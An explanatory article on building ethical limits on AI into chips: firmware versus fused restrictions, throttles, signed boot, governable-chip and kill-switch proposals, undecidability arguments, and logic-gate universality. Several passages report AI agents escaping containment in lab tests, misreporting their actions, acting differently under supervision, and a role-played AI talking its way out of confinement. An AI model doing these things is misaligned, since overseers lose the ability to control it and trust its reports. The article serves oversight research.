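# Enforcing ethical limits on AI in computing hardware: making prohibited computations impossible

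## What it would mean for a chip to forbid a computation

A hardware constraint is a limit built into a chip's circuits or package, which software running on the chip cannot change. Ordinary products already contain such limits; an iPhone, for instance, will not start an operating system that Apple has not signed. Some researchers and policy analysts want to restrain artificial intelligence by similar means. The most ambitious version would put an ethical rule into the chip, so that an AI system could not carry out a computation the rule prohibits, whatever software it ran. Nobody has yet demonstrated such a chip.

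### Bits, gates and AI accelerators

A digital chip works on bits, which are 0s and 1s usually represented by low and high voltages. A logic gate is a small circuit that turns one or more input bits into an output bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Designers combine gates into adders, adders into multipliers, and so on up to processors with billions of transistors, the tiny switches that make up the gates. A few kinds of gate, suitably combined, can carry out any computation, a property called universality. Nothing at the gate level indicates what a calculation is for, so the same multiplier can brighten a pixel in a video game or multiply two numbers in a language model or a weapons simulation.

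An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres. Most of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying the numbers in large grids and adding up the products. A workload is the job a chip is running, such as training a model or answering users with a finished one. In training, the developer feeds the model a lot of data and adjusts its internal numbers to improve its output. Developers spread a big training run over thousands of chips, so each chip handles only a fragment of it.

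Hardware is the chip's circuits, which are fixed at the factory. Firmware is low-level software, stored on the device, that runs the hardware and can usually be updated. The rest of the software sits above the firmware and includes the operating system, applications, and drivers, which the operating system uses to control devices. A limit in firmware can look to a user like part of the machine, but anyone able to install different firmware can remove it.

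### Four meanings of "impossible"

People call a computation impossible on a chip in four different situations: the chip has no circuit for it, the circuit is locked, the circuit is deliberately slowed, or the chip checks each program and blocks some.

Leaving a circuit off a chip may not prevent a computation, because software can sometimes perform it on the circuits that remain. Scientific simulations often need double-precision arithmetic, in which each number takes up 64 bits. AI models need far fewer bits, and NVIDIA has been giving more of the space on its chips to low-precision circuits. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (Hayashi, Hoshino and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's B300 chip of 2025 has over 90 per cent fewer double-precision units than the previous generation. The researchers tested software that compensates for such a shortage on another NVIDIA card,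 the RTX PRO 6000, whose native double-precision matrix multiplication runs at 1.85 trillion operations per second. The software splits each long number into small pieces, multiplies the pieces on the low-precision circuits and reassembles the product. An existing program that does this on circuits for eight-bit integers reached the equivalent of 36.39 trillion operations per second, nearly twenty times the native speed.

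Hayashi and colleagues then did the same with four-bit circuits, which can represent only fifteen values. Doubling those values gives the whole numbers 0, ±1, ±2, ±3, ±4, ±6, ±8 and ±12, and every whole number can be written in base 13 using only these as digits. The faster of their two versions replaces one double-precision matrix multiplication with 76 four-bit ones. It still ran at 15.26 trillion operations per second on the largest matrices, without the slowdown that normally comes from lacking a dedicated circuit. In their tests, its answers were also more accurate than those of NVIDIA's native routine.

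Intel's attempts to disable a feature of its processors show that a restriction in firmware is easier to undo than one in the chip itself. The company's twelfth-generation processors, code-named Alder Lake, contained circuits for AVX-512, a set of instructions that handle 512 bits at a time. Intel had told the press that the instructions would not work on these chips, but Tom's Hardware's *Intel Nukes Alder Lake's AVX-512 Support, Now Fuses It Off in Silicon* recounts that motherboard makers found ways to switch them on. Intel released new firmware that disabled them, and the manufacturer MSI then gave users a setting that restored AVX-512 by switching back to older firmware. Finally, Intel turned to fuses, tiny links inside the chip that the manufacturer breaks permanently and that no firmware can restore. Intel says that it will fuse off AVX-512 on Alder Lake mobile products and most desktop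 ones, and that certain early desktop chips shipped without this change. On those chips, the instructions still work with the old firmware. Even on a fused chip, a programmer can do the same arithmetic more slowly with narrower instructions.

Slowing a circuit makes a computation less worthwhile but still leaves it possible. In February 2021 NVIDIA introduced a graphics card, the RTX 3060, with a limiter that halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to keep miners from buying up cards meant for gamers. To protect the limiter, the card accepted only firmware and drivers that carried NVIDIA's digital signature. The following month NVIDIA released a driver for developers that lacked part of the throttling code. As Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, the company could not repair the mistake because the driver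 was genuinely signed, had no expiry date, and was already in circulation. Windows users could now mine at full speed, although some other checks remained, such as one on the width of the connection between card and computer.

A limiter can also be built into the circuits. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated several that restrict a GPU's access to its own memory, and the strongest cut performance by up to 80 per cent. Software, including drivers, could not switch such a throttle off because the design gives software no interface to it. Even at an 80 per cent cut, a job would still finish, but it would take about five times as long. Ma and Forzani accept this because they want to allow time for an investigation, or to push whoever is running the system towards a smaller and weaker model.

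The remaining method is to check a program before running it. When someone switches on an iPhone, its processor first runs code from the Boot ROM, a memory that is written when the chip is made and that software cannot change. That code contains a cryptographic key for verifying Apple's signatures, and Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes a chain in which each piece of software must pass its check before startup continues. The check establishes who approved a program and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the program computes. The RTX 3060 cards that accepted the faulty driver performed their signature check correctly. Checking programs is the most flexible of the four methods because it can in principle cover any kind of computation, including one that uses only ordinary circuits. But a person or procedure has to judge the program first, and the chip enforces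 that judgement even if it is wrong.

### From Asimov's robots to controls on chips

The idea of building morality into a machine is older than the microchip. Isaac Asimov first set out his Three Laws of Robotics in full in his 1942 story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; it must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with either of the others. The laws are built into the robots' "positronic brains", but Asimov's account of how they are built in changed. In the early stories they are safeguards that engineers add. In "Little Lost Robot" the engineers produce some robots with a shortened first law, because the standard models keep trying to rescue people from harmless radiation. In later stories the laws are part of the mathematics of the brain,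 and nobody knows how to build a working one without them. A roboticist in *The Caves of Steel* thinks it would take a century to redevelop the theory from scratch. No real proposal makes ethical limits essential to how a chip works. Chips work without them, so a designer has to add any limit, and another designer could leave it out.

Asimov drew many of his plots from conflicts between his laws of robotics, and the computer scientist De Kai, in *Chasing the Mirage of "Ethical" AI*, takes those conflicts as a reason to abandon the whole approach. He argues that ethical principles constantly conflict in real situations and that people disagree about how to resolve the conflicts. He adds that developers cannot hardwire ethical laws into machine learning, because modern AI systems absorb the culture around them and are not logic machines. This second objection applies to writing laws into the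 model, but it is weaker against a chip, which can remain a logic machine whatever the model running on it has learned. The objection about conflicting principles applies fully to a chip, because a circuit needs a rule that somebody has already made definite.

The proposals that brought such controls into policy debate had a narrower purpose. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, a plan for enforcing export rules through the chips themselves. It outlines a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence. The licence is a signed digital message that lets a chip operate for a limited amount of work or time. CNAS noted that much of the necessary technology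 was already in wide use. For example, Google uses on-chip mechanisms to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many multiplayer games rely on a hardware module to prevent cheating.

Tim Fist, one of the plan's three authors, saw a use beyond export control. In *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024), he suggests protocols that would let a developer deploy a model only after it had scored above some threshold on an evaluation, "let's say for safety". This is closer to an ethical rule, though the chip would only enforce the evaluation's result. Knight also reports that in November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, and the startup Mithril Security demonstrated the use of an Intel processor's security module to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model.

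By the autumn of 2026 the debate had moved to emergency shutdown. In September, Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reported a suggestion by Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, that each data-centre chip should stop operating unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. Nitzberg said an AI kill switch was currently "more of an aspiration than a reality". In November, *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, pointed out that a shutdown can act at many levels, from the power supply of a single chip or a whole data centre up to the software, and that broader interventions cause more collateral disruption. Cutting power to a chip stops permitted computations as well as prohibited ones. A chip would need some way to distinguish between them to block only the prohibited ones.

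### Why put the limit below the software

Most current safeguards on AI are software. Developers train models to decline certain requests, filter their inputs and outputs, and limit which files and tools they may use. Ma and Forzani argue that these measures weaken once a model works as an agent, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. An agent needs broad permissions to be useful, and it runs in the same software stack as its constraints. It may be able to change its configuration files, behave differently when it detects supervision, or misstate what access it needs. Conventional access control assumes that a person is accountable for every process, but an agent may pursue something that the person who launched it never intended.

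NVIDIA (2026) gave a similar reason when it announced its Open Agent Safety Platform that September. Several leading AI laboratories had reported that agents escaped containment during testing, and some of the agents misreported what they had done. The platform's Sentry component runs on a separate processor that sits on the only path between an agent and its model. In *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, Lacsina reports NVIDIA's claim that the system can quarantine an agent within milliseconds, and describes it as a safety net that enforces preset boundaries, not a universal off switch.

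Sentry is the closest product on the market to a chip with an ethical limit, but it differs in two ways. First, *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes rules about which models, tools and data an agent may access, and about whether the agent's software matches an approved version. None of these rules concerns whether a computation is ethical. Second, Sentry is software. It is protected because it runs on a processor that the agent cannot reach, but the people who operate that processor can still change Sentry's policies.

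Separation therefore provides much of the protection, and some of it is available without new circuits. A hardware constraint goes further because even an agent that has taken over the whole software stack has nothing to rewrite. In their threat model, Ma and Forzani assume, without testing it, that neither an AI system nor a person holding the chip can alter its circuits. The drawback is that a bad rule in a blown fuse stays for the life of the chip, whereas NVIDIA can correct a bad policy in Sentry with an update.

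### Six tasks for a designer

A designer would have to complete six tasks to make a chip forbid a computation on ethical grounds. Nobody has shown a chip with all six completed for an ethical rule.

1. State the rule, precisely enough to settle which computations break it.
2. Find a signal that carries the rule, meaning something a circuit can measure that differs between prohibited and permitted computations.
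3. Detect violations, without so many false alarms that the chip becomes useless for legitimate work.
4. Make the circuit refuse, by stopping the computation or never starting it.
5. Keep the constraint in place when the chip belongs to someone who wants it gone.
6. Demonstrate that all this works, to people who did not build it.

NVIDIA's mining limiter is a useful comparison because it targeted one workload. Its rule was easy to state because Ethereum mining was a specific, publicly documented algorithm. The card and its driver detected that algorithm well enough to halve its speed, though they did not block it. Within weeks, however, an error by NVIDIA undid the constraint.

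Research on AI chips has mostly addressed the tasks separately. Ma and Forzani work on the circuit's response and leave detection to others. The CNAS design enforces a rule about who holds a licence, and covers both refusal and keeping the constraint in place. It would need hardening against attackers with physical access to the chip, which CNAS estimated would take leading firms between 18 months and four years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into those that monitor how people use chips, those that verify claims about that use, and those that enforce limits. Enforcement is the least developed of the three. According to Ma and Forzani, most such mechanisms are still policy proposals that engineers could not yet build from.

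## Stating an ethical rule that a circuit could test

A drug company can use a program that predicts toxicity to screen thousands of candidate medicines and discard those with high scores. Someone looking for a poison can run the same program on the same molecules and keep those with high scores. The chip does the same arithmetic on the same data for both users, who differ only in what they do with the results. A rule such as "do no harm" would permit the company's run and prohibit the poisoner's, but a circuit that examines only the computation cannot distinguish them. The chip could require each user to declare a purpose, but the poisoner could declare the same purpose as the company.

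### What a definition of harm requires

*Quantifying Harm* (2022) reports over 29 references to "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the EU's AI Act. Stakeholders told the European Commission that the term needed a definition, but a good one has proved difficult to find. Even a good definition would not be enough for a circuit to test the rule. The proposal classifies systems by how severe and how likely a possible harm is, so the circuit would also need a number for each and a threshold.

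*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) offers a formal definition of harm as a starting point. It uses a causal model, which is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, plus equations for how each variable depends on its causes. The designer gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is, and sets a default utility for what would normally happen. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default and some other event would have led to a better one.

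A computer could evaluate this definition, but only after somebody supplied all the parts. For the toxicity program, the model would have to cover who receives the scores and what they are likely to do. The choice of default also matters, because if the default is a world in which patients get the new medicine, a chip that refuses the company's run itself causes harm.

Experts also disagree about the definition of harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes causal accounts, on which a decision harms a person if it causes her harm, from counterfactual ones, on which it harms her if she would have been better off without it. If the poisoner could easily have obtained the same scores from another computer, the victim would have been no better off had this chip refused, so the run is not harmful on a counterfactual account but can still count as harmful on a causal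 one. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, quotes the philosopher Derek Leben on everyday difficulties, such as whether it harms people to insult them, lie to them or trespass on their property. Leben adds that any action could lead to harm, so a machine without a threshold for likely harm could not do even basic tasks.

### A perfect harm tester would solve the halting problem

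*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that even if designers agreed on an exact list of harmful actions, no procedure could determine, for every program and input, whether running the program would do harm. The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly in all cases.

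If a program H could always predict correctly whether a program would stop, somebody could write a program D that takes any program's code and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code as input. D would then loop forever if H predicted stopping, and stop if H predicted looping. When D was given its own code, H's prediction about D would be wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

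Alfonseca and colleagues reduce the harm question to this one:

1. Assume there is a perfect tester, which takes any program and input and always returns the right answer about whether running them would harm people.
2. Pick any program P and an input for it. Running P harms nobody, because it runs in isolation from the outside world.
3. Write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, carries out a harmful action.
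4. The new program does harm exactly when P halts, since otherwise it never reaches the harmful action.
5. Run the perfect tester on the new program. A "yes" means that P halts, and a "no" means that P runs forever.
6. This would work for every P, so the tester would solve the halting problem. Therefore the perfect tester cannot exist.

They then apply the result to a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. To contain it, a controller would have to test each program and block the harmful ones. By their definition, a superintelligence can simulate any program, so the controller would need the impossible tester. They conclude that any practical controller must make some errors, although the error rate could be arbitrarily small.

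In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general result about every property that depends only on which outputs a program produces for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, the property is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

### Three responses to the argument

In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge objected that engineers do not need to judge arbitrary programs. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is perfectly predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER also rejects the assumption about superintelligence, because designers could build a very capable AI that does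 not execute arbitrary subroutines.

This is a good answer for a developer who chooses an AI system's code. It helps a chip designer less, because buyers expect an accelerator to run whatever they load onto it. A test on a general-purpose chip would have to handle arbitrary programs, including ones written to defeat it.

Fox instead objects that Rice's theorem does not cover every trait people want in a machine. The theorem is about what a program outputs. Having exactly 50 internal states, for example, is a fact about how a machine is built, and anyone can check it by counting. Fox argues that being "contained" also depends partly on how a machine works. Two machines might give identical outputs while one briefly writes a secret into its memory, where an observer could read it. He suspects that being "moral" also depends on speed. His example is a driverless bus full of schoolchildren that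 will go off a cliff unless it chooses between three bad trajectories in less than a second.

If Fox is right, Rice's theorem alone does not settle whether these traits are decidable. They may still be undecidable, and he expects that containment is. His evidence is role-playing experiments in which a person acting as a confined AI persuaded human gatekeepers to release it three times out of five. These suggest that containment is difficult in practice, but they are weak evidence for a mathematical claim. The six steps above do not use Rice's theorem, so Fox's objection leaves them mostly intact. They fail only if running P can be harmful in itself, or if the rule includes a time limit, which a program that runs forever would break.

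In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) takes the opposite view from Fox, treating safety as purely a matter of what a system does. He argues that no method of checking a highly capable AI can be at once sound (it never passes an unsafe system), complete (it passes every safe one) and tractable (it finishes in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). He also argues that when systems rewrite themselves, under his conditions, no algorithm can determine in advance whether a safety property will survive the next change, and a system checked only after the change acts unchecked in the meantime. A chip could close that gap by blocking the new version until it passed the check, but this would add a delay after every change.

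### What changes on a real chip

Turing's proof concerns machines with unlimited memory. A chip with $M$ bits of memory has at most $2^M$ states. If it runs for more than $2^M$ steps without new input, it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. So in principle, somebody could run any program on the chip for long enough to determine whether it halts, or whether it ever reaches a state on a list of harmful ones.

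*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is no practical help. One megabit of memory, a tiny amount by modern standards, allows $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ states, a number with more than 300,000 digits. The checking computer needs only about twice the memory of the one it checks, to hold a copy of the chip's state and a counter of the steps so far, although the paper says it would have to be much bigger. The obstacle is the time needed to work through so many states. Checking a neural network on every possible input is also impractical, because an input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, has roughly $10^{301}$ possible values.

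Gumbau Mezquita reaches a similar conclusion from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they need. For one fixed finite system, the question is decidable, but in the worst case it is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If P ≠ PSPACE, no polynomial-time procedure can answer it for all specifications. He also concludes that no procedure faster than exponential exists for some specifications, but this does not follow from that assumption. He proves that certifying a property across all possible finite hardware is undecidable, but a designer working with one chip does not need to do that.

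Some weaker rules can be tested. A circuit cannot determine whether an arbitrary program will ever do something on the harmful list, but a tester can find out whether it will do so within a million steps on a given input by running it in isolation for that many steps. Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems that always stop after a limited number of steps. Developers already limit the steps in a single answer from a language model, but a program that calls the model repeatedly, such as an agent, needs its own limit.

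They also suggest checking each output instead of proving a property of all possible outputs. A judge function examines the model's answer, and if it rejects the answer, the system returns a safe dummy answer. The combined system always satisfies the judge, whatever the model does, provided that the model and the judge both finish running. This requires extra computation and reduces accuracy somewhat, but the main difficulty is writing the judge function. A judge that receives only molecules and toxicity scores would treat the drug company and the poisoner alike.

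The simplest way around undecidability is for the chip to refuse every program that nobody has shown to be safe. The chip then refuses the trick program in the halting argument without working out what that program does. The method is incomplete, because the chip also refuses many harmless programs, including some that are safe but cannot be proved safe. One version of this approach is proof-carrying code, in which each program arrives with a proof that a machine can check.

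### Is the rulebook consistent?

Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, has proposed two further limits on specifying ethical rules. One concerns whether a set of rules makes sense at all. In *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, Young (2025) considers a rulebook with ambiguous terms that each have two possible meanings, and constraints on which meanings can go together, and asks whether any choice of meanings satisfies every constraint.

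In his example, an AI must be helpful, be honest and protect privacy. "Helpful" can mean giving users what they request or serving their best interests. "Honest" can mean not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions, and "privacy" can mean not sharing data or keeping no record of conversations. Three terms with two meanings each give eight readings, and $n$ such terms give $2^n$. He adds two constraints on which meanings can be combined. If being helpful means giving users what they request, privacy cannot mean keeping no record of conversations, because the AI needs the conversation history. If honesty means correcting misconceptions, being helpful must mean serving users' best interests.

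Young proves that the general problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time method for solving any one of them would give such a method for every problem in NP. His proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem that asks whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause requires at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "A is true, B is false or C is true". Young turns each variable into an ambiguous term, its two truth values into two meanings, and each clause into a constraint. The proof works, but the translation is so direct that the new problem differs from 3-SAT in little more than terminology.

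The result matters less for a chip than it might seem, because it concerns whether a rulebook has a consistent reading, not whether a computation is harmful. Designers could check for a consistent reading once, before manufacture. With 30 ambiguous terms there are about a billion readings, which an ordinary computer can go through. NP-completeness also describes only the worst case. Both constraints in Young's example involve only two terms, and computers can quickly solve puzzles made entirely of two-term constraints at any size. Young recommends simpler rulebooks, in which settling one term settles the next. He argues that safety still depends on the worst case because attackers look for it, but attackers do not write the rulebook.

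Ambiguity is a bigger problem. Five of the eight readings in the example satisfy both constraints, but they differ on all three terms. This rulebook would therefore pass a consistency check that left the meaning of every term unsettled. Young treats checking whether all consistent readings give the same meaning to the terms that matter for safety as a separate problem, and conjectures that it is harder. He thinks an AI that finds several readings should stop or consult a person, but a circuit's designer must choose one in advance.

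Young also proposes a test based on speed. He argues that an AI that responds quickly to a complicated question about its rules cannot have checked them completely, because NP-hard problems typically need exponential time in the worst case. The usual precise form of that assumption is the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, which holds that there is some constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ on problems with $n$ variables.

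In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ times a polynomial. The exponent grows more slowly than $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes the hypothesis. Neither algorithm runs in polynomial time, so the question of whether any NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm (P versus NP) remains open.

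The refutation removes the exponential bound behind Young's speed test but makes no practical difference to checking rulebooks. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer's memory. The speed test was already unreliable, because a fast response can come from a complete check if the rulebook is easy.

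### Can a rule capture all of "harm"?

Young's other limit comes from information theory. The entropy of an uncertain quantity, written $H$, is the average number of bits needed to specify its value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between two quantities is the average number of bits that one carries about the other. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) explains it as the uncertainty about one quantity minus the uncertainty that remains once the other is known.

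Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, uses $O$ for the truth about whether something is harmful and $I$ for the AI's specification of harm. He claims that whenever $H(O) > 0$, meaning that harm is at all ambiguous or dependent on context,

$$I(O;I) < H(O).$$

The specification always captures less than the whole concept. The argument for this relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source.

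That inequality gives only "at most", not "less than". By definition, $I(O;I) = H(O) - H(O \mid I)$, where the last term is the uncertainty about harm that remains once the specification is known. The strict inequality holds exactly when some uncertainty remains, and $H(O) > 0$ does not guarantee this. If $O$ is a fair coin toss and $I$ is an exact copy of the result, $I(O;I)$ and $H(O)$ both equal one bit. Young's conclusion therefore needs another premise, that some uncertainty about harm always remains, which is close to what he set out to prove.

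That premise holds for the toxicity program. Suppose that a poisoner is responsible for one run in a hundred, and that the program and data are the same every time. Whether a run is prohibited then has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, and the chip's input provides none of that information. By the data processing inequality, no rule computed from that input can provide any of it either, so a more complex rule cannot make up for the missing input.

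A rule can also be safe while carrying no information about harm. A chip that refuses every run of the toxicity program stops every poisoner who tries to use it, even though it gives everyone the same response. This chip would score zero on the ratio $I(O;I)/H(O)$, which Young suggests as a measure of alignment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that an incomplete specification is not necessarily unsafe, because the danger depends on the task, the environment and the actions available.

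An incomplete specification is more dangerous when an AI pursues it as a goal. A reward function scores outcomes for an agent to maximise, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a lower bound on how much information it must carry about people's true preferences to be safe. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about similar ones. Real preferences are more regular and might take fewer bits to describe. A rule that only stops a chip does not have to rank outcomes.

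### Ban, allow or count

A designer who cannot put "harm" into a circuit has to choose something that a circuit can check. One option is a blocklist, which bans particular programs and permits all others. The chip could compute a short fingerprint of each program and compare it with a list. This takes little computation and rarely interferes with legitimate work, but it is easy to evade. Fox cites the padding lemma, which says that infinitely many programs compute the same function. A programmer can always add a useless loop, for example, which changes the fingerprint but not the function. The designer might prefer to ban the function itself, but by Rice's theorem no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program computes it. A blocklist also misses new programs that nobody has listed. If the toxicity predictor is on the list, the drug company can no longer run an unmodified copy,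 but the poisoner can still run a modified one.

An allowlist instead permits only listed programs. Disguising a prohibited program doesn't help, because the altered program is not on the list either. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* describes a software version that sits between a language model and the services it can call, and denies any request outside a declared set. An allowlist also limits how much information can leak, because if only 16 distinct messages can get through, each carries at most four bits.

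An allowlist blocks harmless programs until somebody approves them, which would be a serious burden in research, where people change their code all day. Some useful programs also run other programs. A Python interpreter, for instance, is a fixed program that carries out whatever instructions it receives as data. Approving it would let the chip run arbitrary programs again, unless the list covered the data as well. Even with an allowlist, a poisoner could use an approved toxicity predictor.

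Melo and colleagues propose a way to extend an allowlist without checking every program separately. Designers would start with a few models and operations that they had proved to have some property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This works well for halting, because each layer of an ordinary neural network takes a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers also finishes. Harmlessness is harder to preserve, because a program that predicts toxicity and a program that orders chemicals may each be harmless alone but harmful together.

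The last option is to replace the ethical rule with a limit on something measurable that tends to accompany the danger, such as the total amount of computation. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A limit on computation avoids the halting problem because the chip only has to count operations as they happen and stop at the limit, without predicting anything.

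Counting operations on each chip separately is not enough, however. An accelerator performing $10^{15}$ operations per second would take more than 300 years to reach $10^{25}$, while 10,000 of them together would take about twelve days. A limit of $10^{25}$ on each chip would therefore never take effect. A limit of $10^{21}$ would catch the large training run, but it would also stop any chip that had worked steadily for twelve days, whatever the job. The count has to include every chip working on the same job, so some mechanism must identify which chips those are.

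Even a perfect count of operations would often measure the wrong thing. A limit based on it would block a huge, harmless scientific simulation but allow a toxicity predictor small enough to run on a laptop. The right limit would also change over time, because a better algorithm can achieve the same result with fewer operations. Young instead favours physical proxies, such as limits on a machine's speed, force and reach. These suit a robot arm better than a toxicity predictor, whose harm comes from the list of numbers it produces.

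## What physics and logic gates can rule out

Every computation on a chip uses energy, moves electric charge, takes time and needs wires to carry its signals. Physical law limits all four, and software cannot change those limits. But none of the four depends on what a computation is for. A fuse, for example, could block prohibited computations only if they always drew more current than permitted ones.

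### Energy, charge, speed and wiring

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy that erasing information can take. Before a circuit erases a bit, the bit may be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is 0, whatever it was before. Two possible states have become one, which lowers the circuit's physical entropy by $k \ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, about $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and the circuit has to release heat of at least

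$$E = kT \ln 2,$$

where $T$ is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, a warm room, this comes to about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per erased bit. Temperature is the only variable in the formula, so a bit from a tumour scan and a bit from a bomb design cost the same to erase. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle avoid even this cost by never erasing anything.

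Real chips use vastly more energy than Landauer's bound. Li (2025), in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, a design study for a language-model chip, uses the standard formula for the power that a chip consumes by switching:

$$P = \alpha C V^2 f.$$

Here $C$ is the capacitance, the charge that the wires and transistors hold per volt, $V$ is the supply voltage, $f$ is the clock frequency, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the circuit that switches each cycle. Under Li's assumptions, charging a 5-millimetre wire at 0.9 volts takes about 0.8 picojoules of energy, or about 280 million times Landauer's bound.

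The factor $\alpha$ depends on the data, because a wire uses this energy only when its bit changes. A chip's power consumption therefore reveals something about the numbers passing through it, but not what the result is for. Suppose a medical program and a weapons program use the same adder to calculate 60 + 25, one to total a patient's radiation doses and the other to total a missile's payload. If the adder starts in the same state both times, the same transistors switch, the same charge moves, and the output is 85. Whole programs usually differ in other ways, such as how often they use memory, and a monitor might recognise them by those differences.

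The limit on signal speed also applies to every program. Light travels about 30 centimetres during one cycle of a one-gigahertz clock, and no signal on the chip can travel further in that time.

Leaving out a connection is the closest hardware comes to prohibiting a computation. A signal cannot reach a circuit that no wire leads to, so any operation that needs the missing connection is impossible. On a general-purpose chip, however, software can usually compute the same result using other circuits.

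### Building a missing operation from other ones

A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1, and a designer can build every other kind of logic gate from NANDs. Feeding the same bit into both inputs gives NOT, which flips the bit. A NAND followed by a NOT gives AND. Putting a NOT in front of each input of a NAND gives OR, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Those three gates are enough for any logic function. The designer writes out the function's truth table, which lists the output for every combination of inputs, then uses ANDs and NOTs to detect each row whose output is 1 and ORs to combine the results.

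XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, takes only four NAND gates. Gate 1 receives the inputs A and B. Gate 2 receives A and the output of gate 1, gate 3 receives B and the output of gate 1, and gate 4 receives the outputs of gates 2 and 3.

| A | B | Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 3 | Gate 4 (A XOR B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
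| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When a circuit adds two bits, XOR gives the sum digit and AND gives the carry. A rule against XOR gates would not keep addition off a chip, because designers can build the XOR function from NAND gates.

A buyer cannot rearrange the gates in a finished processor, but software can have the same effect by running the available instructions in sequence and storing the intermediate results. Computer scientists have described machines with only one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different point in the program if the result is zero or negative. With enough memory, such a machine can run any program, although slowly.

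Multiplication is the obvious operation to remove from a chip if the aim is to stop AI, since most of the work in an AI model consists of multiplying and adding. But software can multiply on a chip that has no multiplier. Because 11 is 8 + 2 + 1,

$$13 \times 11 = 13 \times 8 + 13 \times 2 + 13 = 104 + 26 + 13 = 143.$$

A chip with no multiplication circuit can still multiply by shifting and adding. To compute 13 × 11, it can add 13 × 8, 13 × 2 and 13. In binary, multiplying by 2 shifts the digits one place to the left, and multiplying by 8 shifts them three places, much as multiplying by 1,000 in decimal adds three zeros. The whole calculation takes two shifts and two additions. If the chip cannot shift either, it can add 13 to itself to get 13 × 2, then double the result twice more to get 13 × 8. Multiplying two eight-bit numbers by shifting and adding takes at most seven additions.

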